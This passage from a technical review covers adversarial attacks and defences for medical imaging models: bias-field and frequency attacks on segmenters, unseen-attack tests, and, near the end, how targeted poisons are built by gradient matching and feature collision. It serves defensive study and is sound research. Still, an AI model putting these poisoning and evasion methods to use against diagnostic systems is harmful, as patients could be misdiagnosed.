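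Frequency training more than doubled UNETR's score under the frequency attack and raised UNETR++'s by 0.329. Training on PGD protected much less against this attack, and UNETR++ scored lower with it than with no defence.

Hanif and colleagues conclude that their method protects against both kinds of attack, but their figures barely support this for PGD. After frequency training, UNETR scored only 0.032 higher under PGD than it did without any defence, and UNETR++ scored 0.069 lower. Even training UNETR++ on PGD lowered its score under PGD by 0.097. With 18 training scans, UNETR++ may have lost too much general accuracy for the added robustness to show. The undefended network was also not very fragile at this attack budget, perhaps because PGD used coarse steps of 3 grey levels within a limit of 4.

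The frequency attack is a useful extra test for any 3D network. Developers who adopt the training should still compare the trained network with the undefended one under every attack, because comparing only defended networks would not have shown where the training made UNETR++ worse.

### Imitating MRI artefacts

An uneven magnetic field in an MRI scanner can cause a bias field, a gradual variation in brightness across the image. In *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained segmentation models on scans altered with the most harmful bias fields they could find, instead of with pixel noise.

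The attack multiplies the image by a smooth field Φ. A 4 by 4 grid of control points determines Φ, and smooth curves fill in the values between the points. The attacker searches over 16 numbers, compared with 16,384 for a pixel attack on the same 128 by 128 image. Φ must stay between 0.7 and 1.3, so a pixel of 100 can become anything from 70 to 130. This change can be far larger than 8 grey levels, but neighbouring pixels change together, and the anatomy remains visible.

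Each training step starts from a random field and moves the control points once, in the direction that most changes the network's output. Chen and colleagues measure this change as the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the attack, plus a term that compares the edges of the two outlines. The weight update then makes the two outputs more alike. Neither term needs an expert's outline, so the method can also use unlabelled scans, as the KL term in TRADES can.

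Adversarial bias fields helped a U-Net outline the muscle of the left ventricle in heart MRI from the public ACDC collection. With one labelled patient, ordinary random distortions of the training images gave a Dice score of 0.560, and adding adversarial bias fields raised it to 0.650. Adversarial pixel noise reached only 0.570. With three labelled patients, the gain from bias fields was smaller, with scores of 0.796 without them and 0.826 with them.

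In another experiment, they trained only on healthy hearts and tested on healthy people and patients with four kinds of heart disease. The average Dice score rose from 0.841 to 0.868. The largest gain, from 0.805 to 0.847, was in patients who had had a heart attack, and the score for healthy hearts hardly changed.

These experiments measure how well a network performs with scarce labels and on new kinds of patient. They include no adversarial attack, so they don't measure robustness to PGD. Chen and colleagues removed the scanners' bias fields from every image beforehand, so the gains must come from something more general than learning to handle that artefact. The researchers suggest that varied brightness leads the network to rely on shape rather than texture.

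*Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) describes a follow-up method, AdvChain, that combines several kinds of change, including the bias field and PGD-type pixel noise, each with its own limit. For a hospital more worried about a new scanner than an attacker, this family of methods is probably a better fit than training on pixel noise alone.

### A U-Net that judges CT image quality

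*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on a U-Net that imitates people judging whether a faint object is visible on CT. Hospitals can use such a "model observer" to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives adequate images. The network's first half gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 that an object is present, and its second half locates the object. The network does not draw outlines, so the study reports no Dice scores.

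The dataset contained 30,000 CT images of a phantom, a plastic test block with cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. Human observers had rated each image and marked the position of any cylinder they saw. Balli and colleagues attacked the network with FGSM and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error, with no fixed limit on its size. They counted how often each attack changed the network's prediction.

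FGSM changed up to about 75% of the confidence ratings at ε between 0.002 and 0.05, and up to 42% of the locations at moderate ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed 52% of the ratings and 55% of the locations. Balli and colleagues then trained the network on equal parts unaltered and freshly attacked images. After training on rating attacks, FGSM almost never succeeded at ε up to 0.01, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell to 7%, or 13% when they also trained on location attacks. Training on rating attacks alone also made the locations more robust, because both halves of the network share features.

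After adversarial training, the network agreed with the human observers as well as before at every radiation dose tested. This supports Dong's results, which showed only a small loss of performance on clean scans, though both tasks were easy and involved simple shapes.

The 7% figure overstates the robustness. After training, FGSM still succeeded on about 60% of images at ε = 0.1. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no limit on the size of its changes, so it could have made the same ones, and its search must have missed adversarial versions of many images. Even before training it failed on almost half of the images, although attacks without a size limit usually succeed nearly every time. This is possibly because Balli and colleagues had to convert the network's single confidence value into four artificial class scores before the attack could run. They did not test with PGD or AutoAttack.

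They also computed 93 measures of brightness and texture on 723 pairs of original and attacked images, looking for properties that distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Overall brightness hardly changed. Cluster shade, which measures how lopsided the grey levels of neighbouring pixels are, rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the rating and about 20% in successful Carlini–Wagner attacks. It changed little in attacks on the location.

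This suggests that the rating depends on fine texture that people don't notice, which fits Ilyas's explanation of adversarial examples. But the link is only a correlation. Deliberately changing cluster shade and measuring the effect on the rating would test it directly. Another next step would be to use scans of real patients, because a uniform plastic block lacks the varied texture of human tissue.

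### Promptable models

The newest segmentation models outline whatever a user points to. The best known, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), takes a click or a box as a prompt. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) reports that MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, was fine-tuned on 1.57 million pairs of medical images and masks from more than ten types of imaging.

*Robust SAM* (2025) examines the adversarial robustness of the general model, SAM. Song and colleagues cite attacks from 2024 and 2025 on SAM and its successor, SAM 2, including one designed to make SAM segment nothing.

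Recent medical work has focused on poor image quality. *RobustMedSAM* calls MedSAM fragile to variations in quality and tries to combine its medical knowledge with the resilience of a version of SAM built for degraded photographs. *MedFM-Robust* tested MedSAM and a similar model, SAM-Med2D, and found that the most damaging disturbances were mostly specific to one type of imaging. Models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance as fully fine-tuned ones. Combining LoRA with adversarial training could save computing time, but it may bring the same weakness, so developers would need to test for it.

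## Attacks the model did not meet in training

A hospital can't know in advance which attack it will face, so adversarial training is useful in practice only if it also protects against attacks the developer did not use. Researchers call these attacks unseen, but the word covers four different situations:

- A new algorithm searches for harmful changes within the same budget. An example is Square Attack at 8/255 on a network trained with PGD at 8/255.
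- A larger budget lets the attacker change each pixel by more than training allowed.
- A different norm measures the change in another way, for instance by its total size (ℓ2) instead of its largest pixel change (ℓ∞).
- A different kind of alteration, such as blur, speckle, a shift or a change of frequencies, does not fit a per-pixel budget at all.

The min-max objective protects against new algorithms because it doesn't depend on how an attacker finds the change. For any change δ′ within the budget,

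L(f(x + δ′), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

With two possible diagnoses, a network is right when it gives the correct one a probability above 0.5, which means a cross-entropy loss below 0.69. If no change within the attack budget can raise the loss above 0.60, no such change can make the diagnosis wrong, whether it was found with gradients, by random guessing or by attacking another network.

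In practice, a new algorithm can still succeed if PGD misses harmful changes or the network overfits.

In the other three situations, the attacker can reach images that training never searched, and the training objective does not limit the loss on those images. A network may still resist some of these attacks, but only testing can show whether it does.

### A new algorithm within the same budget

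Dong and colleagues tested their PGD-trained ResNet-18 with several attacks they had not used in training. One was the Stabilized Medical Attack, designed for medical images. Its objective has one term that pushes the model's output away from the correct answer and another that stabilizes the search for a perturbation. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack within a fixed ℓ∞ budget.

The table gives accuracies in per cent on the two-class tasks at ε = 8/255, which was also the largest budget in training.

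| Attack | Messidor, undefended | Messidor, PGD-trained | ISIC, undefended | ISIC, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| PGD (used in training) | 0.0 | 43.3 | 12.8 | 35.1 |
| FGSM | 24.2 | 45.4 | 34.5 | 39.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 42.5 | 2.1 | 36.3 |
| Stabilized Medical Attack | 0.0 | 42.3 | 1.7 | 35.0 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 42.1 | 1.6 | 34.8 |
| Square Attack | 0.0 | 43.8 | 2.9 | 40.0 |
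| PGD from MobileNetV2 | 10.4 | 55.8 | 21.2 | 58.1 |

None of the new algorithms lowered the trained network's accuracy more than 1.2 points below its accuracy under PGD. Most of these attacks are similar to PGD, and AutoAttack includes two versions of it. Square Attack is the most independent test because it doesn't use gradients, and it lowered accuracy less than PGD did on both tasks. If the network were masking gradients, Square Attack would usually lower accuracy more than PGD.

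Protection also carried over to AutoAttack with the other training methods. Dong and colleagues report results for 20 combinations of five methods and four tasks with the ResNet-18. In 19 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was at most 4.5 points lower than under PGD. The exception was HAT on the four-grade retinal task, where the difference was 9.6 points.

The PGD-trained network scored about the same under every attack, but this can't be only because it gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis. Its accuracy would then have barely changed under attack, but it fell from 58.8% to about 42% on Messidor and from 61.2% to about 35% on ISIC.

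The transfer attack lowered the trained network's accuracy by only about 3 points on each task. This suggests good protection against an outsider who builds the attack on an ordinary substitute model. An attacker who adversarially trained the substitute might lower accuracy more, but Dong and colleagues do not report that test.

#### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern, δ, that an attacker computes once and adds to every image. This makes the attack practical, because the attacker doesn't have to compute anything for each patient. Hirano and co-workers applied such perturbations to medical image classifiers in 2021. *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?* (Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) lists them among the attacks that have significantly reduced the accuracy of medical models.

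A universal perturbation adds the same δ to every image. If it stays within the budget used for PGD training, only the algorithm that finds δ is new to the network. The strongest δ for a single image does at least as much damage to that image as a shared δ, so accuracy under a universal perturbation can't be lower than accuracy under the strongest per-image attacks at the same budget.

A developer could also retrain a network on images that all carry one universal perturbation, which takes very little computing. But the network would mainly learn to ignore that pattern, and the attacker could compute a new one for the retrained network. Training on a saved set of attacked images has the same weakness. A fair test would recompute the universal perturbation after retraining.

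#### Attacks confined to the lesion

LatAtk, a transfer attack that Li and colleagues published in November 2025, targets the lesion in an image. A U-Net first outlines the lesion, and a second network then generates noise inside that outline in a single pass. The second network's training penalises noise that disturbs the image's texture.

Li and colleagues tested LatAtk on undefended networks. In one test on skin photographs with seven possible diagnoses, they computed attacks on a VGG16 network and used them against a ResNet-50. LatAtk succeeded on 77.1% of images and PGD on 22.9%. When they reduced the task to benign versus malignant, LatAtk's average success rate over all pairs of networks was 37.4%.

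These rates also include some ordinary errors, because an attack counts as successful whenever the target model misclassifies the altered image, even if it also misclassified the original. The ResNet-50 misclassified 11% of unaltered skin photographs.

It is unclear whether LatAtk would make larger changes than a PGD-trained network met in training, because Li and colleagues give the largest change as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are 2.6 and 25.5 grey levels. With a limit of 0.01, every LatAtk image lies within a training budget of 8/255, so training should offer some protection, but with a limit of 0.1 the images can lie far outside that budget. Li and colleagues did not test adversarial training and name it as future work.

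### A larger budget

In a linear model, an attack lowers the score in proportion to its budget. The lesion-based model in the earlier example had a score of 2.0 and absolute weights that summed to 10. An attack at 8/255 lowers that score by 0.31, and one at 16/255 by 0.63. The diagnosis changes only at ε = 0.2, or 51 grey levels. A deep network can lose its protection at a much smaller budget, because its loss may rise sharply just beyond the budget used in training.

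Accuracy falls at an increasing rate as the perturbation grows, even before it exceeds the largest size used in training. The table gives Dong and colleagues' results, in per cent, for the same two-class networks under AutoAttack.

| ε | Messidor, undefended | Messidor, PGD-trained | ISIC, undefended | ISIC, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 12.8 | 57.5 | 36.9 | 57.9 |
| 2/255 | 3.8 | 55.2 | 22.1 | 55.6 |
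| 4/255 | 0.0 | 52.3 | 8.4 | 48.4 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 1.6 | 34.8 |

When the attack budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255, the trained network lost 2.9 points of accuracy on Messidor and 7.2 on ISIC. Doubling it again to 8/255 lowered accuracy by a further 10.2 and 13.6 points, respectively. If this trend continued, little accuracy would remain at 16/255, but Dong and colleagues did not test these networks above 8/255.

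On chest X-rays, adversarial training helped against attacks stronger than those used in training. Under PGD at 8/255, training at 4/255 raised AUC almost four-fifths as much as training at 8/255 did, but both networks still ranked patients worse than chance.

Protection can disappear when the attacker's budget is many times the training budget, as it did when Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested their tissue-slide ResNet. Developers should choose the training budget according to what an attacker might do. They should also test the finished model at two and four times that budget, because testing only at the training budget does not show how quickly protection fades.

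### A different norm

Training under the ℓ∞ norm covers very few ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 includes every change with an ℓ2 size of at most 8/255, because no pixel in such a change can move by more than 8 grey levels. But moving a single pixel by 8 levels uses up an ℓ2 budget that small. Any useful ℓ2 budget is much larger and lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels, moving them by more than 8 levels.

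The two linear models from the earlier example illustrate the problem. The first spread its weights of 0.002 over 50,176 pixels, while the second gave a weight of 0.02 to each of 500 pixels in the lesion. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the second was ten times as robust. An ℓ2 attack with budget ε₂ lowers the score by

ε₂ · √(Σwᵢ²)

The square root is 0.448 for the first model and 0.447 for the second, so the second model loses its advantage. With ε₂ = 5, both scores fall from 2.0 to about −0.24, and the probability of disease falls from 0.88 to 0.44. The attacker changes every pixel by 5.7 grey levels when attacking the first model, and the 500 lesion pixels by 57 levels each when attacking the second. A budget of 8/255 would allow a change of at most 8 levels per pixel.

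The two norms also favour different weights. Suppose sᵢ is the average difference that a disease makes to pixel i, and the model must reach a certain total Σwᵢsᵢ to separate sick patients from healthy ones. Training should give every pixel a weight in proportion to sᵢ to limit the damage from ℓ2 attacks, but put all the weight on the pixels with the largest sᵢ to limit the damage from ℓ∞ attacks, so a model that has to resist both must compromise between the two sets of weights.

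Research on everyday images also suggests that robustness to one attack doesn't automatically extend to others. Sharma and Chen attacked Mądry's defended digit network using the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017). *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* (Lal, Rehman and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack transferred better than PGD when the attacker wanted one specific wrong answer.

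Dong and colleagues' benchmark does not answer this question for medical images, because they used only attacks limited by the ℓ∞ norm. Adding an ℓ2 attack would take little extra work, since the models would not need retraining.

### A different kind of alteration

Some changes that look small to a person are large when measured pixel by pixel. Shifting an X-ray by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but can turn a point on a sharp edge from black to white. That change of 255 grey levels is far outside any perturbation budget used in adversarial training.

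The frequency attack by Hanif and colleagues, described with the segmentation methods, is one of the few medical tests in which such an alteration was absent from training. PGD training, which uses pixel noise, helped one network against this attack but made the other worse, so protection against pixel noise did not reliably extend to it.

#### Distortions of street scenes

Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, found a larger failure on photographs of city streets. Their method, SegRMT, combines spatial and colour distortions. A genetic algorithm tries many sequences, keeps the most harmful, and varies them to produce the next set. A limit on the average pixel change keeps the photographs recognisable.

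The SegRMT attack reduced the mean IoU of an undefended DeepLabv3 network to as little as 6.4%. Mzoughi and colleagues trained versions of the network on images from FGSM, PGD or similar gradient attacks, but these versions scored only 2% to 10% on SegRMT images, about as badly as the undefended network. A network trained on SegRMT images scored up to 68.0% on images from gradient attacks, where the undefended network scored between 8.5% and 21.7%.

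The failure of gradient-based training against SegRMT images is convincing, because those images were new to the networks. The success of SegRMT training against gradient-based attacks is less certain. Mzoughi and colleagues appear to have tested on stored sets of attacked images, and a fresh PGD attack on the trained network would probably have done more damage. The SegRMT changes were also large. At the image quality reported for the most harmful ones, a typical pixel differs by about 16 grey levels, twice the largest change Dong and colleagues allowed.

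#### Removing fine detail

Maliamanis and colleagues tested a similar idea on medical images. Their moment-based attack, Mb-AdA, removes information instead of adding noise. It works as follows:

1. Describe the image as a sum of patterns built from polynomials. Each pattern has a strength, called a moment.
2. Keep the patterns up to a chosen order and discard the rest. Low orders carry broad shapes, and high orders carry fine detail.
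3. Rebuild the image from what remains.

The attacker needs no access to the model, not even to its outputs. At order 200, the attacker keeps 201 × 201 of the image's moments. At order 80, the image is noticeably smoother, and accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 97.8% to 56.2% for an undefended MobileNetV2 and from 99.2% to 82.7% for a DenseNet-201.

They then trained MobileNetV2 on microscope images of breast tissue in four classes. For the defended versions, they added copies of the training images rebuilt at various orders, but no images from FGSM, PGD or Square Attack, so all three attacks were new to the models. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

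| Test images | Ordinary training | Orders 100–200 added | Orders 20–200 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.0 | 81.6 | 88.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 88.3 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 58.3 |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.1 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.2 | 51.7 | 36.3 | 60.0 |

Training with the wider range of orders improved accuracy under every attack in the table. The narrower range had mixed effects, which suggests that the heavily smoothed images provided most of the benefit. They may have led the network to rely on broad shapes, which pixel noise barely changes.

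Maliamanis and colleagues hoped to find a "universal defense method", but their attacks were too weak to show that a defense was universal. They computed the FGSM and PGD changes on a model trained on unrelated data. With pixel values from 0 to 1, PGD at ε = 0.1 can change each pixel by up to 25 grey levels, yet it left the undefended network 60% accurate. On several tasks, Dong and colleagues' white-box PGD reduced the accuracy of undefended networks almost to zero at less than a third of that ε.

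The test set also had only 60 images. At an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The extra copies might have helped simply by enlarging a training set of 280 images. A comparison with ordinary blurred copies would show whether the moments themselves matter. White-box PGD would test how robust the network really is.

#### Speckle and frequency changes in ultrasound

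Two attacks designed for ultrasound show how much remains untested. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) attacked an undefended U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules. The attacker could submit 500 altered images per clip and see the resulting masks, but did not know the network's weights or design. The attacker also needed a correct outline to measure whether each attempt made the mask worse.

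The speckle attack imitates the grainy noise of ultrasound. It multiplies pixel values by random, slightly smoothed noise that is strongest near the edge of the predicted nodule. The frequency attack breaks the image into waves and randomly shifts the phases of those in a middle band of frequencies, which moves their peaks and troughs. Both attacks try many random settings and keep the most harmful.

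On 31 test nodules, the average Dice score was 0.76 without an attack, 0.47 under the speckle attack and 0.65 under the frequency attack. Dice scores fell by between 0.04 and 0.78 under the speckle attack.

The size of these changes depends on the norm used to measure them. The largest change to any pixel in an image averaged 0.27 for speckle and 0.09 for the frequency attack, or 69 and 23 grey levels. Both are well above an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. But their ℓ2 sizes were 5.9 and 5.0, below the 8.0 produced by changing every pixel of these 256 by 256 images by 8 levels. A network trained with PGD under that ℓ∞ budget would therefore face changes that exceed the budget and are also of a kind it did not meet in training.

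Dietrich and McShannon tried three ways of cleaning up or varying the image before segmentation, without training the model on attacked images. A light blur followed by a median filter worked best against speckle, raising the Dice score from 0.47 to 0.57. None of the three methods significantly improved results against the frequency attack.

The ultrasound results for frequency changes contradict Dong and colleagues' description of input clean-up as a defence that generalises especially well to unforeseen attacks. The results may also overstate the protection against speckle, since the attacker did not adapt to the clean-up. Dietrich and McShannon suggest training on speckle and frequency changes next. Such a study should also include a PGD-trained network for comparison, to find out whether ordinary adversarial training already helps.

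### Training on several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one kind of attack. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the sets of changes that each attack may make, such as an ℓ∞ budget, an ℓ2 budget and a range of speckle noise. The objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over k of ( max over δ in Sₖ of L(f(x + δ), y) ) ]

For each image, the developer runs every attack and trains on the altered image with the highest loss. A gentler version averages the losses. Either way, training against three ten-step attacks takes about 31 times as much computing as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for one attack. The network still has no guaranteed protection against changes that none of these attacks is allowed to make.

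Lal and colleagues tested attacks separately and together on retinal photographs. They started with 1,000 photographs showing mild, moderate or severe diabetic retinopathy, and used flips and rotations to produce 6,497. They trained a DarkNet-53 network on equal parts original photographs and photographs altered by one of three methods:

- FGSM
- speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor and does not depend on the network
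- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that carries an image across the nearest decision boundary

They report one predicted grade for each combination of true grade and attack, so each attack has three predictions. The table shows how many of the three were correct.

| Altered images in training | FGSM | Speckle | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FGSM | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
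| Speckle | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepFool | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All three | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Each network handled the attack it had trained on. The three networks trained on single attacks were right in only 7 of 18 cases when tested on other attacks, while random guessing among three grades would average 6. Training on DeepFool seemed to carry over best, but there are too few cases to be sure.

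The network trained on all three methods labelled 92% of images correctly in a summary test that mixed original and attacked photographs. Lal and colleagues call it robust, but they had trained it on every attack in that test. The result shows that one network can learn to handle three kinds of alteration at once. Testing it on unseen attacks would require a fourth kind.

Some evidence from non-medical images is more encouraging. Lal and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on FGSM, its multi-step version, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner reduced the average success rate of attacks by 27.2% on handwritten digits and 24.3% on small pictures of clothing. Accuracy on clean images remained at 98.7% and 91.5%, respectively. But these training attacks all add pixel noise, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to blur or shifts.

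Multi-perturbations adversarial training (MPAdvT) had no clear advantage over ordinary PGD training against new attacks in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. On the two-class ISIC task at 8/255, it scored 43.5% under Square Attack, compared with 40.0% for PGD training, but it led by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack. On chest X-rays, with training at 4/255 and attacks at 8/255, its AUC was 29.6%, slightly below the 30.4% for PGD training. They did not test it under another norm or on another kind of image alteration, where training on several perturbations might help most.

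None of these medical studies chose a broad set of attacks beforehand and withheld some from training. The disturbances in MedFM-Robust are realistic but not deliberate attacks. A better benchmark would train one network with PGD under the ℓ∞ norm and another on several attack types, then compare both with an undefended network on an ℓ2 attack, a frequency attack and a shift, none of them used in training.

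### Adding a detector

If training can't cover every attack, a second model could look for altered images and send them to a doctor. Dong and colleagues describe such a detector, g, which learns to return 1 for attacked images and 0 for unaltered ones. Its training loss is

L(g(x + δ), 1) + β · L(g(x), 0)

The weight β sets how much the detector's training emphasises unaltered images. The detector can also miss attacks it did not meet in training, because it learns from the δ that the developer chose. A white-box attacker can also look for a change to the image that makes the classifier wrong while keeping the detector's output low.

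The detector could instead learn only what ordinary scans look like and flag anything unusual, so the developer would not have to guess the attack. In a semi-supervised version, unlabelled scans would help train both the classifier and the detector, because neither the KL term of TRADES nor the detector requires a diagnosis. The classifier would handle small changes within its training budget, and the detector would catch larger or stranger ones. The detector would probably also flag harmless scans from a new scanner. If it wrongly flagged 2% of 500 scans a day, doctors would have ten extra scans a day to review.

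Attacks that make small, well-hidden changes are harder to detect. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work found attacked medical images easy to detect because the noise extended well beyond the lesion. LatAtk leaves the image outside the lesion unaltered, so a detector that performs well on images attacked with PGD may miss it.

For segmentation, Dietrich and McShannon suggest a check that doesn't need a separate detector. The software would segment several slightly varied copies of each scan and flag any scan whose outlines disagree for a doctor to review. Dietrich and McShannon have not yet measured how many attacked scans this would catch or how many ordinary scans it would flag by mistake.

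## Training against poisoned data

Adversarial training, as described so far, protects a finished model against altered images. Researchers have also used it against poisoned training data in two ways. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) proposes creating poisons during training and teaching the model to resist them. This method is meant to stop attackers who want particular images misclassified. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses and tests ordinary adversarial training on data that an outsider has already poisoned, as a defence against attackers who want to ruin the model's accuracy on all clean images.

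### Poisons made by the defender

Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's next model to call one particular scan healthy. In targeted poisoning, he leaves that scan, the target, unaltered and slightly changes some of the training images instead. These images keep their correct labels, so an expert who checks them finds nothing wrong. Write x_t for the target, y_t for the wrong label the attacker wants, x_p for the poisoned images and θ(x_p) for the weights that result from training on them. The attacker solves

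min over x_p of L(f(x_t; θ(x_p)), y_t)

Finding the optimal poisons exactly would require retraining the network after every small change to them, so attackers use approximations such as gradient matching. The attacker computes two gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, one for the target image with the wrong label and one for the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker then changes the poisoned images until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. As a result, each training step on the poisoned images also moves the network towards the wrong diagnosis for the target.

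Feature collision is another shortcut. The attacker changes the poisoned images until their features, the network's internal description of them, nearly match the target's. The network then tends to give the target the same label as the poisoned images.

Geiping and colleagues build such an attack into every training step:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Assign each image at random to a poison group, with probability s, or otherwise to a target group.
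3. Choose the most common label in the poison group as the wrong label for the targets.
4. Alter the poison group within the budget ε, using a few steps of gradient matching, so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
5. Merge the two groups, keep all the correct labels, and update the weights.

With s = 0.75, a batch of 128 images contains about 96 poisons and 32 targets. PGD training changes each image to raise the loss on that image, whereas this method changes images for their effect on other images. The defender doesn't know which image a real attacker has chosen, so the method uses random targets instead. The defender also doesn't need to know which training images are poisoned, or to have any that are known to be clean.

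The defender has an advantage over a real attacker because he can compute poisons on the network he is training, while the attacker computes them on a substitute network. Geiping and colleagues therefore used only 5 attack steps per batch, compared with 250 in the original gradient-matching attack.

They tested the method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, mostly over 20 trials with different targets. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and used it when training the substitute network. Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs are feature-collision attacks, and MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training.

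| Attack | Layers the victim trains | Undefended | Defended with the same attack | Defended with gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | all, from scratch | 69.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient matching | all, from scratch | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | all, from a pretrained network | 80.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Poison Frogs | last layer only | 100.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
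| Hidden-trigger backdoor | last layer only | 55.6 | 24.8 | 3.3 |

Training on gradient matching also protected the network against the other attacks, so the defender didn't need to know which attack to expect. The exact rates are uncertain because no successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In the gradient-matching test, the defence reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes.

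Geiping and colleagues also compared their defence with ordinary adversarial training and with two filters that remove suspicious images before training. The attacker used Bullseye Polytope to alter 1% of the training images by up to 16/255, and the victim trained only the last layer.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, % | Clean accuracy, % | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.0 | 8 |
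| Filter: activation clustering | 0 | 91.3 | 7 |
| Filter: spectral signatures | 0 | 92.1 | 9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5 | 77.8 | 42 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5 | 59.0 | 43 |
| Defender-made poisons, s = 0.5 | 70 | 89.8 | 35 |
| Defender-made poisons, s = 0.75 | 10 | 88.6 | 40 |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered clean accuracy by at least 14 points, while training on defender-made poisons lowered it by about 3 points. The filters did best, but the test favored them because many poisons clustered around one target and the filters were given the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't know. Geiping and colleagues found their own method much stronger than the filters when the victim trained the whole network from scratch on gradient-matching poisons.

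They explain the protection from the network's features. In an undefended network, the poisons' features cluster around the target's, which causes the network to assign the target to the poisons' class. The defended network assigns poisons near the target to the target's class, as if they were mislabeled images of that class.

Some of this protection remains when another developer reuses the network. Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with their defence and retrained its last layer on poisoned data without any defence. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% for an ordinary base network. A hospital that can't afford the full training might therefore benefit from downloading a network that someone else has defended.

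Geiping and colleagues did not test the method on medical images, so its value for scans is still unknown. Small batches may be a practical obstacle, because 3D networks often train on only a few scans at a time, and a batch of 8 would leave about two targets per step. A medical test should also cover the insider in Abtahi's scenario, who wants errors across a whole group of patients rather than on one chosen image.

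### Ordinary training on data someone else poisoned

Tao and colleagues study what they call delusive attacks. The attacker slightly changes the training images, leaves their labels correct, and wants the resulting model to do badly on clean images in general. Their argument for adversarial training is short. Let x be an original image and x̂ = x + δ its poisoned version, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The developer has only x̂ and the correct label y. If he runs adversarial training with the same budget, the attack searches every image within ε of x̂. The original is one of them, because x = x̂ − δ. Therefore

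L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ′‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ′), y)

The left side is the loss on the clean image, which the developer has never seen, and the right side is the loss that adversarial training lowers. Suppose a poisoner with a budget of 8/255 moves a pixel from 120 to 126. Training with the same budget covers 118 to 134, which includes the original 120. Training at 4/255 covers only 122 to 130, so it does not limit the loss on the original image.

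Tao and colleagues' main theorem is this inequality averaged over all images. It holds for any norm if the labels are correct and the developer's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's.

Their simplified model of the data also shows how the training undoes the harm. Take a pixel that is on average 3 grey levels above a midpoint in sick patients and 3 below it in healthy ones. A poisoner with a budget of 6 levels can misuse this faint cue in two ways:

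- He can reverse it, so that the pixel is 3 levels below the midpoint in sick patients. An ordinary network learns the cue backwards and applies it wrongly to clean images.
- He can exaggerate it to 9 levels. The network then trusts the pixel too much and neglects better evidence.

Adversarial training with a budget of 6 levels helps against both the reversed and the exaggerated cue. An attack during training can flip the reversed cue of 3 levels, so the network learns to ignore it. The same attack reduces the exaggerated cue from 9 levels to 3, its original strength. Tao and colleagues prove that in the full model, which combines one strong cue with many faint ones, reversal does more harm than exaggeration, and robust training lowers the error on clean data in both cases.

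They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and six attacks, each of which poisoned the whole training set with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. L2C, an earlier attack by other researchers, trains a separate network to produce the poison. The table gives the percentage of clean test images classified correctly. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training (PGD) |
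|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| L2C | 15.8 | 17.1 | 82.8 |
| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.7 | 17.3 | 84.2 |
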